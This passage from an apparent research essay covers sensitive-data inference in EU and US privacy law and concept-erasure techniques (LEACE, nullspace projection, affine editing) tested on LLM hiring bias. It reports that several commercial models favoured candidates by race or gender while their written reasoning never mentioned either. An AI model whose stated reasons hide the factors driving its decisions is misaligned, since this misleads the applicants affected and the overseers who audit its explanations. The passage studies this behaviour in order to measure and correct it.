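A defender of unawareness can answer that overcharging women relative to their risk is acceptable. The law forbids setting prices by sex even when sex predicts risk, so it has always required some borrowers to subsidise others. Unawareness also blocks the most direct misuse. A prejudiced manager can't add a penalty for race to a model that has no race column, and would have to build a proxy on purpose, which leaves evidence and still counts as disparate treatment. Prince and Schwarcz accept that withholding the attribute and its obvious proxies may stop people who discriminate intentionally, but they object that it doesn't stop a trained model from discriminating.

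Defenders can also resist the demand to remove every proxy, because many proxies carry legitimate information. Income and credit scores correlate with race, but they also bear on whether someone can repay. Lenders can learn about local house prices even from a zip code. Gillis finds no reliable way to separate the part of a variable that is only a proxy from the rest. One proposal she discusses, the "input accountability test", would ban any variable whose irrelevant part is correlated with a protected attribute. She doubts that even traditional credit variables would pass.

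Prince and Schwarcz suggest reversing the default, so that a model may use only variables a regulator has approved. This would exclude the clothing store and the Facebook group. Gillis objects that the traditional variables most likely to be approved are themselves proxies, and that the restriction could hurt people with little credit history, who are more often Black or Latino. Standard credit scores count mortgage payments but often ignore rent. She cites a CFPB report on one lender whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model and charged 16% lower interest rates on average. A short list of approved inputs could take away such gains.

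A regulator could instead allow most variables and check whether each works as a proxy, using the test that Prince and Schwarcz describe. But that test requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. US law forbids lenders to collect this information from most applicants for non-mortgage credit, so auditors estimate race from surnames and addresses, which are themselves proxies.

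## Rules about sensitive data when sensitive facts can be inferred

Auditors estimate race from surnames and addresses, which are not sensitive in themselves. Many privacy laws let companies use ordinary personal data fairly freely but allow them to use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, only under strict conditions. A company can infer a sensitive fact from ordinary records alone. Lawmakers and courts then have to decide whether the strict conditions apply to that fact, and whether they also apply to the records it came from.

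### What Facebook likes give away

A sensitive fact can be inferred from records that have no obvious connection to it. In 2013 Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel published a study of more than 58,000 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook likes and profile details. They compressed each person's likes to 100 numbers and trained a simple predictor on them. Given one Black and one White user, it could tell which was which 95% of the time. The figure was 88% for a gay and a straight man, and 85% for a Democrat and a Republican. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so most of the information came from likes that look harmless.

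*The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026) cites the figures for race and party as rates of correct identification, but they are AUCs, the measure that Gillis used for Boston mortgages. An AUC measures how well a predictor can tell a member of a group from a non-member when given one of each. Picking a small minority out of a whole population is harder, and a predictor with an AUC of 0.88 can be wrong about most of the men it labels as gay. Still, the study supports the warning by Dwork and colleagues that deleting a profile field would not hide someone's sexual orientation.

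People can't keep a sensitive trait private just by not disclosing it. A company could take a predictor trained on volunteers who disclosed the trait and apply it to users who did not. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that because seemingly irrelevant data can support such inferences, nobody can anticipate which of their data need protection.

### Article 9 and a partner's name

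The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives its strictest protection to special category data. Article 9 defines these as data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify a person. It bans processing such data, with exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care and information that people have manifestly made public. A company can often process ordinary personal data without consent by relying on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the person's own.

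Until the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-184/20 in August 2022, it was unclear whether Article 9 covered facts that have to be inferred. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. One director refused to file. A partner's name is not on the Article 9 list, but if a man's partner has a man's name, readers can deduce his sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing the name therefore counted as processing special category data. It interpreted "reveal" to include revealing something indirectly, "following an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing" (quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*).

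The ruling applies to far more than declarations of interests. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* points out that it covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person". The law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, warned that companies may not escape Article 9 by removing the sensitive categories from a database and also need to check whether an application uses proxies. Removing a sensitive category is therefore not a reliable defence, because a lender that deletes ethnic origin but keeps the district may still be processing data that reveal ethnic origin.

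### Websites and medicines

In the Lithuanian case, any reader could draw the inference with little doubt. The Court's next two judgments involved companies whose data supported less certain inferences.

Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, began with an order by the German competition authority against Meta, which linked people's Facebook accounts to records of their activity on other websites and apps. The German court that referred the case mentioned gay dating sites and the websites of political parties. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies if the processing can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else, even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. If a company collects a mixed set of data as a block and can't separate the items, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. The Court left it to the German court to decide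 whether Meta's data revealed such information.

Inferences are often wrong, and Holder (2020) observes in *The Legal Status of Inferences* that no organisation can be completely certain that an inference is true. After the Meta judgment, a mistaken guess about someone's religion has the same protection as an accurate one.

In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court held that a German pharmacist who sold medicines through Amazon was handling health data when he collected customers' names, delivery addresses and order details. Its reason was that there was a certain degree of probability that the medicines were for the customers themselves. The medicines were available only from pharmacies, but not all of them needed a prescription, and a customer might have been buying for someone else. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, had considered any conclusion about a customer's health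 too speculative for Article 9.

Together, these judgments mean that ordinary data can become special category data when they make a sensitive fact likely enough, whatever the company intends. The Court has given no figure for how likely the fact must be.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, a draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws, was leaked. The draft would have undone this line of cases by limiting most of Article 9's protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, so the partner's name would probably have lost its special status. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* calls this change to special category data the most controversial proposal in the leak. The Commission dropped this change before publishing the package on 19 November, as Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy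 rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*.

The published version would instead add an exception, Article 9(2)(k), allowing the processing of special category data that end up in AI training sets, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. Under the Commission's text, developers would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data. If they still found such data in a training set or in the model itself, they would have to remove them. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could leave the data in place but would have to keep them from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

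The proposal therefore makes removal the first choice but allows an output restriction as a substitute. This approach works better for sensitive records that end up in the training data than for inferences. A developer can search a training set for medical files and delete them, but a model can infer a user's religion even if the training set never contained a file about that user. The proposal does not explain what removing that ability would involve.

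None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change, and added safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl expected one in February, but *Digital Omnibus*, published in December by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes the Parliament's talks as paused because of a split in its largest group, the EPP.

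If the Council's text became law, the line between ordinary and special category data would matter even more. The text would let companies train AI on ordinary personal data on the ground of legitimate interest, though Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text assumes the company's interest outweighs the person's. If noyb is right, a company would have a strong incentive to describe its data as ordinary, and the three judgments would be the main obstacle to doing so.

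### The AI Act's ban on biometric categorisation

The EU's AI Act restricts some kinds of inference directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited anyone from selling or using a system that categorises people individually from their biometric data "to deduce or infer" their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover inferences about sex, age or health. It also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer may still sort photographs by race to check that a training set is balanced.

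The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one meant to assign people to categories based on their biometric data, except where this is a necessary technical part of another commercial service. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines, which do not bind the courts, that split the ban into conditions that must all be met. For example, the system must categorise people individually and must do so to deduce or infer one of the listed traits. One banned system described in the guidelines analyses photographs on a social network to guess users' political orientation and send them targeted messages.

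Neither the Act nor the guidelines cover a system that encodes a listed trait but never reports it. Song and Shmatikov's classifier, for example, categorizes people by gender from their faces, and gender is not a listed trait. Race could be decoded from the classifier's representations, but only a separate probe assigned anyone to a racial group. The ban probably does not apply to the classifier, because the Act's definition depends on purpose.

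The result would be different if the system were designed to infer the hidden trait. Suppose a shop's software uses camera footage to sort customers into racial groups, then outputs only the number of the advertisement to show. The ban covers this system because it categorises people individually to infer their race, even though the shop's staff never see anyone's race.

A harder case is a trained model whose choice of advertisement depends on race, although nobody designed a step to detect race. One could argue that the model infers race, since its choice would change if the apparent race changed, or that it only responds to faces and its purpose is to choose advertisements. The Act doesn't define "deduce" or "infer", so the question is open until a court decides.

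The GDPR may reach further, because under the Meta judgment the company's aim is irrelevant. If someone could work out a person's race from the gender classifier's 64 numbers, the numbers might be special category data even if nobody does so. But then most photographs of faces would be too, since anyone looking at them can guess the person's race. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices avoid this result by making the classification depend on purpose. Footage of someone in a wheelchair is not special category data in itself, but Article 9 applies if somebody processes the footage to deduce such data.

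That guidance is older than all three judgments and is hard to reconcile with the one on Meta. The judgments concerned information that a person or a company could read, such as a published name or a medicine order. None concerned numbers that a network overwrites a moment later, so EU law also gives no clear answer to the question in dispute over the French camera law, whether analysis counts when only the alert reaches anyone. The case for applying Article 9 is stronger if a company stores the representations next to people's names, because it could then run a probe on those representations at any time.

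### Sensitive data for finding bias

Article 9 makes it hard for auditors to obtain the race labels they need to test a model. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, process special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also control access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

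In a separate proposal on the AI Act, the Commission sought to extend this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, Mondaq reports. The EU's data protection regulators asked for clear limits, so that companies could use the permission only where strictly necessary and where the possible harm from bias was serious enough. The Council's March 2026 position restored the strict necessity standard, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with most of the remaining members abstaining, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*.

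The permission shows the limits of classifying data by type. A company can use the same list of people's ethnic origins to discriminate or to find discrimination, so the Act's rules have to depend on how the company uses the list.

### Inferences in California and Colorado

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and states have written their own. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, behaviour, intelligence or similar traits. Consumers can ask a business for the personal information it has collected about them. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that this right extends to inferences the business generated internally, even if it started from public records that the Act does not itself protect. A business may withhold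 an algorithm that is a trade secret, but it generally has to disclose what it concluded about the consumer.

Under Bonta's reading, a business must disclose an inference only if it uses the inference to build a profile of the customer. A business that works out a customer's full postal code just to deliver a parcel need not disclose it. By the same reasoning, a business would have to disclose a note in a customer's file that she probably has diabetes, but probably not race information that a lending model happens to encode.

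A consumer may have the right to see an inference but not to delete it. California's right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which excludes inferences the business produced itself. Speakers on a panel reported on by StateScoop described this gap as common, saying that state laws often leave inferences out of both deletion rights and definitions of sensitive data.

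Colorado is an exception. The rules under its privacy act define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate a trait such as race, religion, health or sexual orientation. IAPP's *Privacy by proxy* gives the example of deducing someone's religion from location data showing a visit to a mosque. A company normally needs consent to make such an inference. It can proceed without consent only if it meets several conditions, including that the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and that the company deletes the inference within 24 hours and does not share it.

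This approach avoids treating every shopping list as a medical record, because the special rules start only when a company uses the list to indicate a medical condition. But the list can remain ordinary data when it is sold to another company, which may be much better at drawing the inference. The rules also apply only when somebody uses information to indicate the trait, so they probably do not cover a trait that a model represents internally but nobody uses.

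### Solove's dilemma

Solove, an American law professor, argues that privacy laws run into problems whether or not they cover inferences. Most rely on companies announcing what data they collect, so that people can agree or refuse. If the laws don't cover inferences, people who agree to share one fact give away others without knowing it. If they do, companies have to announce inferences in advance, but AI finds patterns nobody predicted. He concludes that individual control over personal data has become "a complete farce".

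Rules on sensitive data face a similar choice about whether to cover inferences. If they don't, a company can compute facts it may not collect. But Solove had earlier argued in *Data Is What Data Does* that if data that give rise to sensitive inferences are themselves sensitive, then nearly all personal data arguably are, and most organisations are already breaking the law.

Ordinary purchases can together reveal a sensitive fact, just as a lender's weak proxies can. Suppose that 5% of a shop's customers have a certain illness, and that the shop sells ten everyday products that ill customers are each twice as likely to buy as healthy ones. If the purchases are independent among ill customers and among healthy ones, each purchase doubles the odds of illness, which start at 5 to 95. One purchase raises the probability of illness from 5% to only 9.5%, but five raise it to 63% and all ten to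 98%.

Solove is right that a law can't classify these purchases one at a time, but that doesn't mean it must treat them all as sensitive. A court could require that the data make the sensitive fact more likely than not, which would exclude a single purchase but include five together. The pharmacy judgment already refers to a degree of probability, and courts apply similarly vague standards in many areas of law. The clearest cases, such as an order for a medicine, would still be easy to decide.

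A threshold would still have two odd consequences. To find out whether its records meet the threshold, the shop would have to try to predict which customers are ill, which is the inference the law is supposed to discourage. And because the answer depends on the best available predictor, unchanged records could become sensitive when a better model appears. Solove would drop the categories and regulate according to harm and risk. Classifying data as sensitive seems workable for obvious cases, but it is a poor guide to what a model with thousands of inputs may compute.

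### A right to reasonable inferences

The Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a different remedy, a "right to reasonable inferences". They argue that European data protection law gives people too little control over what others conclude about them. The right would apply to high-risk inferences drawn from large-scale data analysis. An inference is high-risk if it damages someone's privacy or reputation, or if someone uses it for an important decision even though it is hard to verify, for instance because it is a prediction or an opinion.

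A company would have to justify such an inference before relying on it. A lender that wanted to predict repayment from Facebook likes, for example, would have to explain why likes are an acceptable basis for the prediction and why the prediction is relevant to the loan, and show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. An applicant could later challenge the inference as unreasonable.

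This proposal largely avoids the objection that nearly all data are sensitive, because it doesn't require anyone to classify the likes. The lender has to justify one prediction, however many others the same data would support. The phrase "damages privacy" could become as broad as "sensitive", but a company could at least list the predictions it relies on, which it can't do for everything a future model might infer. Deciding what makes a basis acceptable is harder, because a regulator and a lender could agree on every statistic and still disagree about whether likes should affect credit.

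The right is much less useful against inferences that a company doesn't know its model makes. A lender could document its repayment prediction thoroughly without noticing that the model also represents and uses race. The requirement of statistical reliability would not expose this, because a stand-in for race can make predictions more accurate, as the example with two districts showed. An applicant could object that race is an unacceptable basis for the decision, but would first need evidence that the model depends on it.

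## The case for removing the information from inside the model

An applicant would not have to prove that a lender's model used race if the model could not represent race. Concept erasure aims for this by changing a model's representations so that a probe can no longer decode a chosen attribute from them. By the data processing inequality, if a layer contains no information about race, nothing computed from that layer alone can depend on race or disclose it. Supporters value this guarantee because it would hold for every prompt, including untested ones.

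Erasure might also solve the problem of proxies. If a lender deletes the race column from its data, the model can still learn to infer race by combining district, surname and many weaker clues. An edit inside the network can act after the early layers have combined these clues, so it could remove the inferred race whichever clues it came from.

The same idea could protect privacy when organisations share representations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays instead of the images, so others can train software to detect a collapsed lung. The representations can also reveal whether a patient had a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. The hospital would want to remove that information before sharing them.

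### Training against an adversary

The early methods changed how a network learns. Edwards and Storkey described one in 2016, in a paper called *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. In adversarial training, an encoder computes a representation and a classifier uses it for the permitted task. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to work out the protected attribute from the same representation. Training adjusts the encoder to minimise

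(task error) − λ · (adversary's error),

so the encoder gains when the adversary does badly. The number λ sets how much task accuracy the engineers will give up for this.

If the adversary does no better than chance, the attribute may be gone, or this adversary may have failed to find it. The method also requires retraining the network, which is expensive for a large language model and impossible for a company that only rents one.

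Researchers are still developing methods of this general kind. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to divide its representation into a "Fair Space", which the classifier receives, and a "Sensitive Space", which it doesn't. Training penalises statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the protected attribute, and rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and that attribute, so that the network encodes the sensitive information in the Sensitive Space instead. In one test, the network has to tell whether a person in a photograph is smiling without relying on gender. The paper also proves an upper limit on how far the groups' average scores can differ, and this limit shrinks as the Fair Space becomes less dependent on the protected attribute.

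A network trained this way still infers gender and stores it in a known place. This training is enough for someone who wants decisions not to depend on gender, but not for someone who objects to the inference itself.

### Removing one direction at a time

Other methods do not change the network's weights and instead edit its representations with simple geometry. Suppose that each person's representation is only two numbers, x and y. The two people in group 1 are at (3, 1) and (1, −1), and the two in group 0 are at (−1, 1) and (−3, −1).

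A linear predictor multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Here x − y separates the groups perfectly, since it equals 2 for both members of group 1 and −2 for both members of group 0. We can disable this predictor by removing each point's component in the direction (1, −1), which makes x − y zero for everyone. Group 1 becomes (2, 2) and (0, 0), and group 0 becomes (0, 0) and (−2, −2). But x + y still averages 2 in group 1 and −2 in group 0, so a linear predictor can still partly decode the group.

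*Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, therefore repeats the step. The method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear predictor of the attribute, removes the direction it uses, trains another predictor on what is left, and continues until no linear predictor does better than guessing. In our example, the second round removes the only remaining direction and moves all four points to (0, 0), which erases the group along with everything else the points contained.

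Real representations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the damage is less complete, but it can still be large. In one experiment, researchers used 20 rounds of removal to erase parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from BERT's representations. This deleted 360 dimensions, and a probe could still identify parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

A shorter method compares group averages instead of training predictors. The averages in the example are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which differ only in x. Setting x to 0 turns both groups into (0, 1) and (0, −1), so one step is enough. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues tested this "mean projection" on gender in word representations. It prevented linear predictors from recovering gender about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection,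 and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### Why equal averages are enough

A representation is linearly guarded when no linear predictor can use it to predict the attribute with lower average error than a constant guess. This must hold for any convex measure of error, such as the squared gap between prediction and truth. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, proves that a representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same for every group.

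One half of the proof shows that if the groups have the same average point, no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. Take a predictor with weights a and constant c, which gives a person at point x the score a·x + c. Replace each person's score with the average score in their group. Because the loss is convex, this can't raise the average loss (Jensen's inequality). Because the predictor is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average point. The groups share the same average point, so everyone now has the same score. That score is a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor.

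For the other half, suppose that the averages m₁ and m₀ differ, and let p be the share of people in group 1. Start from the best constant guess and change the weights slightly. Under the usual loss for training classifiers, the loss falls fastest if the weights move in the direction

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀),

which is the covariance between the representation and group membership. Unless this is zero, a small step lowers the loss, so some linear predictor beats the constant.

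The theorem partly answers the objection that a rule about a model's internals would have to specify how decodable race may be and by which probe. A regulator could require linear guardedness, and an inspector could check it by comparing two averages, without training a probe. The inspector would still need access to the representations and a set of inputs labelled by race.

The standard has limits even for linear predictors. He and colleagues note that a linear score can still be useful for ranking people when the groups' averages match, because their distributions may differ in shape. They also note that the guarantee covers the data used to compute the edit and doesn't automatically extend to new data.

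### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the averages equal, including the useless one that moves every point to (0, 0). LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply by a fixed matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

r(x) = x − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{+1/2} (x − μ).

- x is a representation, now written as a single list of numbers, and r(x) is its edited version.
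- μ is the average representation over all groups.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how pairs of numbers vary together.
- Σ^{1/2} is the matrix that gives Σ when multiplied by itself.
- Σ^{+1/2} undoes Σ^{1/2}. Multiplying by it "whitens" the data, so that they vary equally in every direction. (The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, which also works if the data don't vary at all in some direction.)
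- P keeps only the part of a whitened point that lies along the whitened differences between the group averages. With two groups this is a single direction.

LEACE centres and whitens a point, then finds the part that lies along the difference between the groups. It converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original point.

In the example, μ is (0, 0) and Σ is [[5, 1], [1, 1]]. Whitening moves the point (3, 1) to about (1.26, 0.63), and the four whitened points form a square. The line between the whitened group averages runs in the direction (3, −1). The part of the whitened point along that line is about (0.95, −0.32), which becomes (2, 0) when we undo the whitening. Subtracting (2, 0) from (3, 1) leaves (1, 1).

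The same calculation sends every point (x, y) to (y, y):

| Group | Original point | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| 0 | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both groups now consist of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Setting x to 0 would also have equalised the averages, but would have moved the points by an average squared distance of 5, compared with 4 for LEACE. LEACE moves them less because x and y rise together within each group, so it can use y to identify the part of x that is unrelated to the group and keep that part.

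Engineers need group labels to compute P, but not to apply the formula afterwards. They could therefore use LEACE to edit the representation of a new applicant whose race nobody has recorded.

This example is simpler than real data because the two edited groups are identical, so no predictor could tell them apart. LEACE guarantees only that the groups' averages match, and nonlinear predictors can often recover an attribute from what remains.

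### Erasing gender from biographies

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After they removed gender from BERT's representation of each biography, a linear probe predicted gender no better than chance. The accuracy of an existing classifier that predicted profession from the representations fell slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The classifier also treated women and men more alike. For each profession, the researchers compared how often the classifier correctly labelled the women and the men in it. The typical gap (a root mean square across professions) fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 15.8 points.

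One likely reason is that linear guardedness equalises the averages of all women and all men, while this gap is between women and men in the same profession. He and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no task is correlated with the attribute, any edit that equalises the averages both overall and within each answer also destroys the linear signal for the task.

Editing one layer of a language model may not be enough, because later layers can draw on representations that the edit did not reach. Belrose and colleagues therefore tried editing every layer, working from first to last because each edit changes what the next layer receives. As a test, they removed information about parts of speech from seven language models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions made no difference. The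 increase isn't surprising, since a language model needs grammar to predict text. People who want to remove race from a hiring model expect a much smaller drop in performance, because a good hiring decision shouldn't depend on race.

### Hiring gaps that instructions did not close

The best practical evidence for editing a model's internals comes from Karvonen and Marks. They first showed how easily the simpler alternative of telling the model not to discriminate fails. They based their matched CVs on 111 real ones from information technology workers and used names and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, one of which warned that either favouring or disfavouring disadvantaged groups would cause legal trouble.

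With a short, generic prompt, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6% to 9% when they had to answer only yes or no.

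Small changes to the prompt made these gaps appear and disappear. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought the gaps back. Across all the tests, gaps in interview rates reached 12%, and they always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity statements in Meta's text caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those statements.

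Removing names was not enough either. In another test, the CVs were anonymous except for one line about membership of a college's alumni network. Some CVs listed Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college can signal other things, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models responded to race.

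As with Claude 4 Sonnet, when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed gaps, their written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found similar clues in anonymous CVs when it tested 18 models in a setting based on Singapore. Languages helped the models infer ethnicity, and hobbies helped them infer gender. CVs that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man did systematically better than those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman. Asking the models for reasons did not reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it in some of them.

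### Affine concept editing, step by step

LEACE was hard to apply here. It needs labelled examples of the attribute, and nobody can label each token of a long CV as Black or White. Karvonen and Marks used a related method called affine concept editing, which moves a representation to a neutral point along a chosen direction. They carried out these steps separately at every layer:

1. They ran the model on invented scenarios in which names or other details signalled a person's race or gender. They then averaged the representations for each group, which gave two averages for race and two for gender.
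2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's. They divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that a few very large numbers would not dominate, and scaled the whole list to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. When the model read a real CV, they replaced the representation v of every token with v − (v·u − b)u, making this correction for race and for gender.

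The last formula sets the token's position along u to the midpoint. If the average for one group is 6 along the race direction and the average for the other is 2, the midpoint is 4. Tokens at 7 and 1 would both move to 4, and everything at right angles to u would stay the same.

Moving everything to zero would have been simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In those models, zero was probably far from anything the later layers normally receive, whereas the midpoint lies between values they regularly receive.

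The labels in step 1 described invented people, so an employer could make this edit without collecting any real applicant's race. This avoids the difficulty that auditors face under laws on sensitive data.

### Results and costs

The edit requires access to a model's internals, so Karvonen and Marks could try it only on four open models. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every prompt they tested, and typically to below 1%. It also worked in the college test, although the race direction came from unrelated scenarios with no alumni networks. This result is their best evidence that the models had been responding to race and not only to prestige.

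They checked general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. They also recorded the share of candidates each model accepted under the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
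| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

The loss was negligible for two models, small for the third and noticeable for Gemma-3 12B, at 3.71 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias. That is plausible for Mistral, since closing an 11-point gap by lowering the favoured group's rate would lower the average by 5.5 points. It is less convincing for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. Raising the rate for half the candidates by 12 points would add only 6 points to the average. The edit therefore probably made this model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer might accept but would want to know about.

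These results show that the edit stopped race and gender from affecting most decisions, but not that the models could no longer represent race. Karvonen and Marks say they wanted to neutralise the influence of these attributes on decisions, without necessarily erasing the concepts. The edit also doesn't guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations in step 2 usually tilts u away from the line between the group averages, so removing u can leave part of the difference in place. The experiment supports the claim that internal edits can prevent misuse better than instructions do, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they prevent leaks.

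### Race subspaces that did not transfer

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) gave two small models fictional university and job applications in which only the name suggested the applicant's race. Google's Gemma 2B admitted 62% of applicants with White names and about 50% of those with Black names.

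Instructions again failed. Telling Gemma not to discriminate increased the differences between races, and other wordings made it reject everyone.

Nguyen and Tan then looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry the model's information about race. They replaced the part of one applicant's representation that lay in a candidate subspace with the same part of another applicant's. They adjusted the subspace until this replacement changed the model's answer the way swapping the names would have. The best subspaces had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and reproduced the effect of a new name about 85% of the time.

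Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races reduced bias by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. Bias here means how much the decision varied across races for the same qualifications. Deleting the subspace worked even better for admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone.

Nguyen and Tan then tested whether the subspace from the admissions task would work elsewhere. It reduced bias in hiring by 63%. But when they presented the same admissions profiles as a bulleted list, averaging within the subspace cut the acceptance rate from about 41% to about 4%. When the profile stated the applicant's race outright, the method did hardly better than averaging the entire representation, which suggests that the subspace contributed little. The subspace transferred even less well in the other model, Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B. They concluded that a universal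 representation of race "remains elusive".

If a bulleted list in the prompt can change where a model represents race, an edit fitted on one prompt may miss that information in another, or damage something else. This is a serious problem for the case for removal, because the main attraction of removing the information is that it works whatever the prompt.

Karvonen and Marks knew of this result, and deliberately took their directions from invented scenarios and tested them on real CVs. Several differences could explain why their edit transferred better. Their models had 12 to 27 billion parameters, while Nguyen and Tan's had 2 or 3 billion. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per attribute instead of 500 dimensions, and edited every token at every layer instead of only the last token at one layer. They also compared only two racial groups. Neither study varied these choices one at a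 time, so we can't tell which mattered.

### Later tests

The two studies also differ on which groups the models favour. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) may explain part of this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They sent 24,024 pairs of applications to each of 14 models and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between model generations. Only one model favoured White-associated names, and it also favoured men.

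The reversal is a reason to edit a model's internals rather than apply simple corrections to its scores. A bonus for Black candidates that balanced an older model would make a newer one more biased. An internal edit that moves both groups to a midpoint doesn't require knowing which group the model favours.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) came closest to replicating the hiring gaps, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They gave seven models the CVs that Karvonen and Marks had used and searched automatically for details that changed the decision but rarely appeared in the models' written reasoning. Every race or gender effect they reported favoured Black or female candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. This confirms the direction of the original gaps, though the largest of those were bigger. They did not try the internal edit, which seems to have no independent replication so far.

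Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, give another reason to look inside the model. They found a direction in models' internal representations that tracks how much expertise a model attributes to someone. Steering Llama-3-8B away from expertise, by adding a chosen direction to its representations while it ran, cut its hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%. Race, gender and income shifted the models' scores along the expertise direction, sometimes when the answers showed no difference between groups. An audit of outputs could therefore pass a model that might discriminate under another prompt, although such a shift may never affect a decision.

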